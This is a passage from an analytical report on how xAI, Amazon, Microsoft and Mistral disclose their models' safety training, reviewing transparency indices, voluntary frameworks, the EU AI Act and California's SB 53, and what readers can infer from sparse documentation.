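The order is similar in the Transparency Index, but these grades provide even less information about safety training. Judging by their titles, none of the 37 indicators covers how a company trains its models to refuse harmful requests or be honest. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company publishes its system prompts and its rules for model behaviour, which correspond to the first item on the checklist. They also include whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

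Anthropic could have earned its B+ for information sharing while disclosing little about training. The Future of Life Institute praises the company for publishing its behaviour rules and system prompts. A reader could learn from these what Anthropic wants its models to do without learning how it trained them to do it.

xAI's F, on the other hand, hides a fairly informative model card. The institute's main criticisms are that it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, that the company's tests for dangerous capabilities have large gaps, and that nothing ties the results to decisions about release. These are serious complaints, but they don't bear on whether xAI describes its safety training better or worse than other companies do.

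The grades for current harms come closer to measuring the results of safety training, because they draw on several public safety benchmarks. For example, the institute tells Mistral to improve its "weak safety benchmark performance". But the grades also cover privacy, watermarks, responses to serious incidents and military use, so a company could train its models well and still get a poor grade because of its defence work. The reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much the benchmarks counted.

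The institute changed its criteria less than the Transparency Index did, and 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on incidents and military use, are both in the current harms area, where xAI got an F, so they may explain part of xAI's fall from a D to an F overall.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Mistral Large 4 came out later, so the F grades for xAI and Mistral don't reflect the refusal rates the companies have published for those models.

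## What have the four promised, or been required by law, to disclose?

Since May 2024, all four developers have made public promises about safety, and laws in the EU and California now require some developers to publish certain documents. These promises and laws mostly concern severe risks, test results and training data. Only EU law clearly requires developers to describe their training methods, and that description goes to a regulator.

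### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all four developers, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They each promised a safety framework, which xAI was late to deliver. According to the text in ETO AGORA, they also promised to explain how they would keep severe risks within set limits, for example by "modifying system behaviours". Safety training modifies a system's behaviour, so a developer could hardly keep this promise without mentioning it.

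However, a mention might be enough to meet the commitments. They cover only severe risks from the most capable models, so a developer could leave out how it trains a model to respond to someone who is thinking of suicide. Developers may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. Because the commitments are voluntary, each developer decides for itself whether it does.

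### What the frameworks promise

| | Framework | What the company promises to publish | Place of safety training in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Nothing about particular models | One of three listed safeguards against misuse |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Information about safety and security evaluations | An example of a safeguard |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Capabilities, limitations, evaluations and risk level; a summary of safeguards | An example of a safeguard |
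| Mistral | None public as of December 2025 | – | – |

Microsoft comes closest to promising an account of safety training. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft promises to write model documentation that includes a summary of "safety and security mitigations". The framework's first example of a safety mitigation is "harm refusal", which means making the model withhold dangerous information. But one sentence about refusal training would satisfy this promise, and Microsoft doesn't make clear whether the documentation is for the public or only for customers.

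Amazon promises to publish information about its evaluations when it launches a frontier model, in documents such as service cards. It lists supervised fine-tuning and human feedback among its current safeguards and says it works with subject experts to source the training data. It doesn't promise to publish anything more about this training.

xAI now promises less than it used to. In its December 2025 framework, xAI listed several things it "may publish", including benchmark results. That committed the company to very little, but the June 2026 version has no such list. xAI now writes that it will document the results of its risk assessments, without promising to publish them. It also dropped its numerical limits, including the one on dishonesty.

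In both versions, xAI writes that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data", as a side effect of other post-training. If so, safety training accounts for only some of Grok's refusals.

The June framework also makes it less clear what Grok should refuse. It describes training the models to decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Dual-use work can serve peaceful or harmful ends, so this could include much ordinary biology and security research. Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI described refusals more narrowly, as aimed at severe harm and crime.

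Mistral was one of the Seoul signatories that had not published a safety framework as of December 2025, according to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising it to "publish a full safety framework". Mistral has signed an EU code that requires a framework for the most powerful models, so it may have one that it hasn't made public.

### What EU law requires, and for whom

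The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It requires developers to disclose different amounts of information to the public, business customers and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| Who gets it | What the developer must provide | Must it cover training methods? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used in training | No |
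| Businesses that build the model into their own products | Capabilities and limitations, technical details for integration, and the type and origin of the training data | No |
| The AI Office, on request | Technical documentation, including the training process and the main design choices | Yes |

If a model poses "systemic risk", its technical documentation must also describe alignment and fine-tuning where they apply, which should cover most safety post-training. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office must protect trade secrets, so customers and researchers may never see the description. Still, a regulator could use it to check a developer's public claims about safety training.

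The Act exempts many open-source models from the second and third duties, unless they pose systemic risk. A small open-weights model can therefore be exempt from the only duty that covers training methods, although it depends on its safety training more than most models do.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has the same legal duties on transparency and copyright as the others, but must show by other means that it meets them.

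xAI signed the chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) that is most relevant to safety training. The chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including how they trained it and what they did to make it safe. Its examples of safety measures include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Signatories have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary need only describe the safety measures at a high level.

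The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or have the model recalled. A request for information need not be public, so the Commission could already be questioning a developer without outsiders knowing.

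### What a training summary contains

xAI's summary, like Mistral's for Ministral 3 8B, has little to do with safety training. xAI updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) on 12 August 2026 to cover Grok 4.6, which is Grok 4.5 with further training.

The form is mainly about the amount and sources of data. xAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. Its sources include public web pages, posts on X, licensed material and conversations with Grok. For Grok 4.6 it added anonymised records of people's work in the coding tool Cursor.

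xAI says it filtered the data for "quality and safety", which is not refusal training. It also says that other AI models may have generated training examples for several purposes, including safety. This is slightly more informative than Mistral's summary, but xAI doesn't say whether the examples showed refusals, how many there were or how it trained on them.

The AI Accountability Lab reports that it could not find a summary for Amazon Nova 2, which it dates to 2 December 2025, four months after the duty began for new models. Amazon may not have published one, or may have put it somewhere the lab didn't look. A summary that specialists can't find is of little use to the public, and it would probably add little about safety training.

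### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

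A common rule of thumb puts the computing power at six operations per parameter per token of training text. Microsoft trained Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, on 4.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (14 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4 \times 10^{23}$$

That is 0.4% of California's threshold and 4% of the EU's. Models with a trillion parameters may also fall below California's threshold, because many of them use only a small part of the network for each token.

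The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI's parent, SpaceX, easily exceed that amount, but Mistral might not.

| | Must publish |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | A transparency report on each new frontier model, with its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer |
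| Large frontier developers | The same report, with summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the developer's framework; also the framework itself |

A model card can serve as the transparency report, which does not have to describe training. A large developer would have to mention safety training only if its framework treats the training as a step against catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the report does not have to cover training a model not to help burglars.

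Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires them to keep the redacted information for five years. These safeguards apply only to documents the law requires, so a developer that never writes an account of its safety training does not have to explain its absence.

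Large developers must also justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. Microsoft's framework includes a list of changes, and the company explains that new laws prompted the revision. xAI's June framework has no such list, though the company may have published its reasons elsewhere.

### Did the Grok 4.5 card break the law?

SB 53 requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the deployment of a new frontier model. Programmers could use Grok 4.5 from 8 July 2026, but its card is dated 14 July. If the card was the transparency report, it was six days late.

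xAI has only a narrow defence under the legal definition of "deploy". Deploying a model includes making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Since Musk had announced a public release for 9 July, xAI could argue that the first day was still part of beta testing, which would reduce the gap to five days. It would be harder to argue that people who used a released model for ordinary programming over the following days were mainly evaluating it.

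xAI has two better defences. The first is that Grok 4.5 may not be a frontier model under the law. xAI gives no figure for computing power in its training summary, so readers can't check this there. But the company stated in its December framework that the document complied with SB 53, which suggests that it expected at least some of its models to be covered.

The second is that xAI may have published the required information elsewhere on 8 July. A launch page and terms of use could give the release date, intended uses and restrictions, but would be less likely to include the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that large developers must publish by the same deadline. If Grok 4.5 met the computing threshold and those summaries first appeared in the card, xAI broke the publication rule on a plain reading of the law.

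Law firms' readings of the law support the strict deadline. DLA Piper (2025) writes that developers must publish the report "by the time they deploy" the model, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes publication before or at the same time as deployment. Neither firm was discussing Grok, and no official or expert appears to have published a view on the Grok 4.5 gap. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. But the law would not have required a card published on time to include any more about safety training than the late one did.

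### New York's RAISE Act and federal policy

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't apply when Grok 4.5 came out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) had already noted the New York bill's similarity to California's SB 53, and later amendments brought the two closer together. Both laws are aimed at large developers of frontier models, with a revenue threshold of $500 million, and require them to publish how they manage severe risks. New York's is stricter about serious incidents, which developers must report to the state within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Neither law requires developers to disclose publicly how they trained their models to refuse.

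The US has no comparable federal disclosure law for frontier models. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before a wider release. This is voluntary, and developers can let officials examine a model without telling the public how they trained it.

### Does any rule require a public account of safety training?

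None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public how it trained a model to be safe. A developer may have to name refusal training as one of its safeguards, but it need not describe the data, the method or the effect. Of the six items on the checklist, the public rules cover the last most fully, because SB 53 requires a release date and a separate report for each new frontier model.

The law may discourage detailed promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A company that promised to publish refusal rates from before and after safety training would therefore take on a legal risk that a vaguer framework would avoid. This could help explain why xAI removed its list of possible publications, but xAI also rewrote its framework in the language of the EU code, and the list may not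 have fit the new structure.

None of these laws required Microsoft to publish its detailed paper on Phi-3. Microsoft published it before any of the disclosure duties began, and the models it describes are far too small to count as frontier models under California's law.

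## What can a reader infer when a developer says little?

A brief account of safety training is only weak evidence that a developer did little of it. Developers who train their models carefully also have reasons to disclose little, and a model's refusals may come from a system prompt, a filter or another model. Other passages in a developer's documents can make one explanation more likely, though they rarely prove it correct.

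### Why an account might be thin

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did little safety training | An open statement to that effect; many harmful answers when the safeguards are off | Mistral's warning that it had not tuned its open models for safety |
| The developer did it but kept it secret | A policy of confidentiality; good results with no method | Mistral's refusal rates for Large 4, beside its policy of keeping its training private |
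| The model inherited its refusals | A named parent or teacher model; training text written by other models | Ministral 3 8B, which Mistral built partly with its earlier models |
| The developer relied on filters or prompts | More detail about these than about training; test scores only with them on | xAI's first card for Grok 4, which gave most of the credit to a system prompt |
| The writers thought it of no interest | Plenty of detail about other training; a ready answer when someone asks | xAI's Grok 4.6 card, which has more on training for useful work |

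More than one explanation can apply to the same developer, as Mistral's three entries in the table suggest. The examples can also be read in other ways. For instance, xAI may have written little about Grok 4.6's safety training because it found the subject dull or wanted to keep the training secret.

Inheritance from another model is especially hard to detect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* lists routes such as training on another model's outputs, imitating its preferences and using feedback from an AI grader. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that only seven of 13 companies disclosed which models their flagship was derived from. Amazon, Mistral and xAI were not among the seven.

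The simplest way to choose between the explanations is to ask the developer. For the 2024 edition of the Index, companies wrote their own reports and made new information public on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. Some had been doing things they had not disclosed, while others had nothing to disclose, including several that said they used no human labour to create training data. Their earlier silence gave readers no way to tell which was the case. The question has to be precise, though. When Dan Hendrycks defended xAI in July 2025, he vouched for its tests of dangerous capabilities but not for its safety training.

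### How much does silence count as evidence?

What a reader can infer depends on how many developers do substantial safety training but write little about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 developers do the training and 48 of those 80 write little about it. Of the 20 that don't, 19 write little. In total, 67 developers write little, and 48 of them did the training. Learning that a developer writes little therefore lowers the chance that it did the training only from 80% to 72%.

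If disclosure is instead normal, and only eight of the 80 careful developers write little, then 27 developers write little in total and eight of them did the training. The chance that a developer who writes little did the training falls to 30%, so silence is much stronger evidence that the training wasn't done.

The 2025 Index gives a rough idea of what companies usually disclose. Eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they applied in post-training, but only three reported how well those safeguards worked. Because most companies don't report the effect of their safety training, a reader can infer little about a particular developer that doesn't. It is somewhat more telling when a developer doesn't say whether it did any safety training, since that is less common.

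A reader can infer more by comparing a developer's documents with its own earlier ones than with a rival's. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that, in the open-weights model cards it examined, the presence of safety terms depended more on who wrote the card than on the model's popularity or technical features. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the cards were. A short card may therefore reflect the company's habits more than anything about the model. When a company departs from its habits, as Mistral did by publishing refusal rates for Large 4, the change is more likely to be informative.

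*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), an audit of the public documents for 14 image and video generators, warns against taking missing documentation as a sign of missing safeguards. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) Several of the most widely used generators, including xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public model card. The warning is right, but customers can be cautious without proof that safeguards are missing. A school choosing a chatbot can reasonably plan as if undocumented safety training did not exist, while accepting that it may.

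### The case for saying little, and the replies

xAI has made the argument from competition in court. A California law known as AB 2013 has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train, test and fine-tune generative AI. This should include safety examples, though the law doesn't require a separate account of them. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". On appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

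xAI's trade-secret claim is plausible for an unusual dataset, but the day after it sued, xAI published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge found the claim too abstract because xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty.

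Competition is a weaker reason to withhold methods than to withhold data. A developer can reveal that it ran DPO on preference pairs from both harmful and harmless requests without releasing the pairs. Keeping a new method secret could give a company an advantage, but most of the methods the four developers name are already published.

Google told the Index that exact figures for computing power and model size, combined with other details, could help bad actors work out how it builds its models. Yet Google did disclose how it protects its models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security. The same is probably true of naming a training method, since attackers can already try their prompts on the product.

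Developers may also say little to limit their legal exposure. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting a risk could invite lawsuits from people the model harms, though no company has admitted this. This explanation applies mainly to failure rates, because a description of careful training might help a developer show in court that it had taken reasonable precautions.

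*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) emphasises the cost of thorough documentation, which needs dedicated staff and information that is often scattered among engineers, safety researchers and communications teams. One company declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy. But even a small team can name its training method in one sentence, and two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66 on the Index, while Amazon scored 39. Both startups sell mainly to businesses, as does IBM, the top scorer, which weakens another company's argument to the Index that such transparency was inappropriate for a business selling to other businesses.

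Some people may think that test results matter more than methods. None of the four developers has openly argued this about safety training, but xAI made a similar argument in court, that no consumer could usefully compare models using information about their training data. The judge found this hard to believe. Mamirov and colleagues also give more weight to results in their scoring system, with 45% of the marks for documenting critical risks and safety evaluations and 4% for risk mitigations. A developer could therefore score 96% without explaining how it trained its model to be safe.

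This view has some merit, because a refusal rate is more useful to a customer than the name of an algorithm. But a test covers only the situations the testers thought of. Knowing the training method can help outsiders predict how a model will behave in others, such as when a customer replaces Grok 4.20's system prompt. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief the institute filed in support of the California law. It argues more broadly that large companies control what the public knows about how AI systems are built, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

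Mistral's case for letting deployers set the safety rules is a reason to do less safety training, not to hide how much it did.

### What each kind of wording supports

| Kind of wording | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about safety | Mistral Large 3 was "fine-tuned for instruction tasks" | The model had post-training | Whether any of it was for safety |
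| Generic stage name | Amazon used "methods like" DPO and PPO on its first Nova models | Amazon trained the models on preferences | Which methods it used to teach refusals |
| Cited paper | xAI's training of Grok 4.20 was "similar in spirit" to deliberative alignment | xAI knew the method and borrowed part of it | Which steps it kept |
| Described procedure | Microsoft AI gave the minimum reward to answers that its judge marked as non-compliant | How the training treated a violation that the judge caught | How often the judge missed one, and how much the rule helped |
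| Measured effect | Microsoft "significantly reduced harmful content by 75%" in Phi-3 | The model did better on the red team's prompts after training | What caused the change, and whether it held for new prompts |

Measured results show whether a model improved, while a description of the method explains what the company did, and a company can publish either in detail without the other.

The grammar of a statement also affects what a reader can infer from it. "We trained this model on 20,000 refusals" is a checkable claim about one model, while "We use supervised fine-tuning to train our models to refuse" could be a description of company policy that nobody has updated. xAI and Amazon have both reused sentences from earlier documents, so a general present-tense statement is weaker evidence about the newest model. A statement that a company "may" do something, such as the mention of refusal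 training in xAI's draft risk framework, is not evidence that the company did it.

### Do published safety methods reach products?

Researchers who develop safety methods have good reason to ask whether companies use them. Counting the methods that companies name in their documents can give a misleading answer, as the case of DPO shows.

Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all name DPO, but only Microsoft clearly describes using it for safety. Mistral mentions it as part of the general instruction training for Mixtral, with no reference to harmful requests. Amazon lists it among its post-training methods but names only SFT and RLHF in its passage on safety. xAI doesn't mention it when describing Grok's safety training, but could have used it anyway. Based on these documents, anywhere from one to four of the developers could have used DPO for safety.

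A count of the safety methods developers name is too low when they use methods without naming them. For 59% of the 2025 Index's indicators about how a model is built, only companies that wrote their own reports scored. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to information that was not public or was hard to find. A count can also miss methods that developers describe in unfamiliar terms. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they reviewed, including 97 for usage information alone. Inherited methods can be missed too, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers may benefit from a safety method that its own card never mentions.

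A count of safety training methods is too high when it includes methods that the developer used for another purpose, dropped, or changed so much that they are no longer the same method. Microsoft's model cards for Phi-3.5 list PPO, for example, while its paper on the safety training of the same models does not. Counting models instead of developers inflates the count further, since one sentence copied between model cards can add a method to every model in a family. Because the safety terms in a model card depend so much on who wrote it, a count across many models may mostly measure how much each company writes about safety.

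Overall transparency scores can't correct these errors, because they depend just as much on what the scorers choose to count. Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI's documentation at about 80%, while the Index gave the company 14 points out of 100. Part of the difference is that the Index scored Grok 3, which had no card reporting safety tests. The rest probably comes from different criteria, since the Index gives many of its points for data, computing power and business practices.

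Researchers can get a more reliable answer by recording whether a developer names a method specifically for safety, which model the developer is referring to, and whether it describes the steps or only cites a paper. They can then report a range, such as one to four developers for DPO, and ask the developers about the uncertain cases.

Published safety research has reached at least one released model. Microsoft used the BeaverTails dataset and a technique from Bianchi and colleagues to train Phi-3, though how much they helped is unknown.
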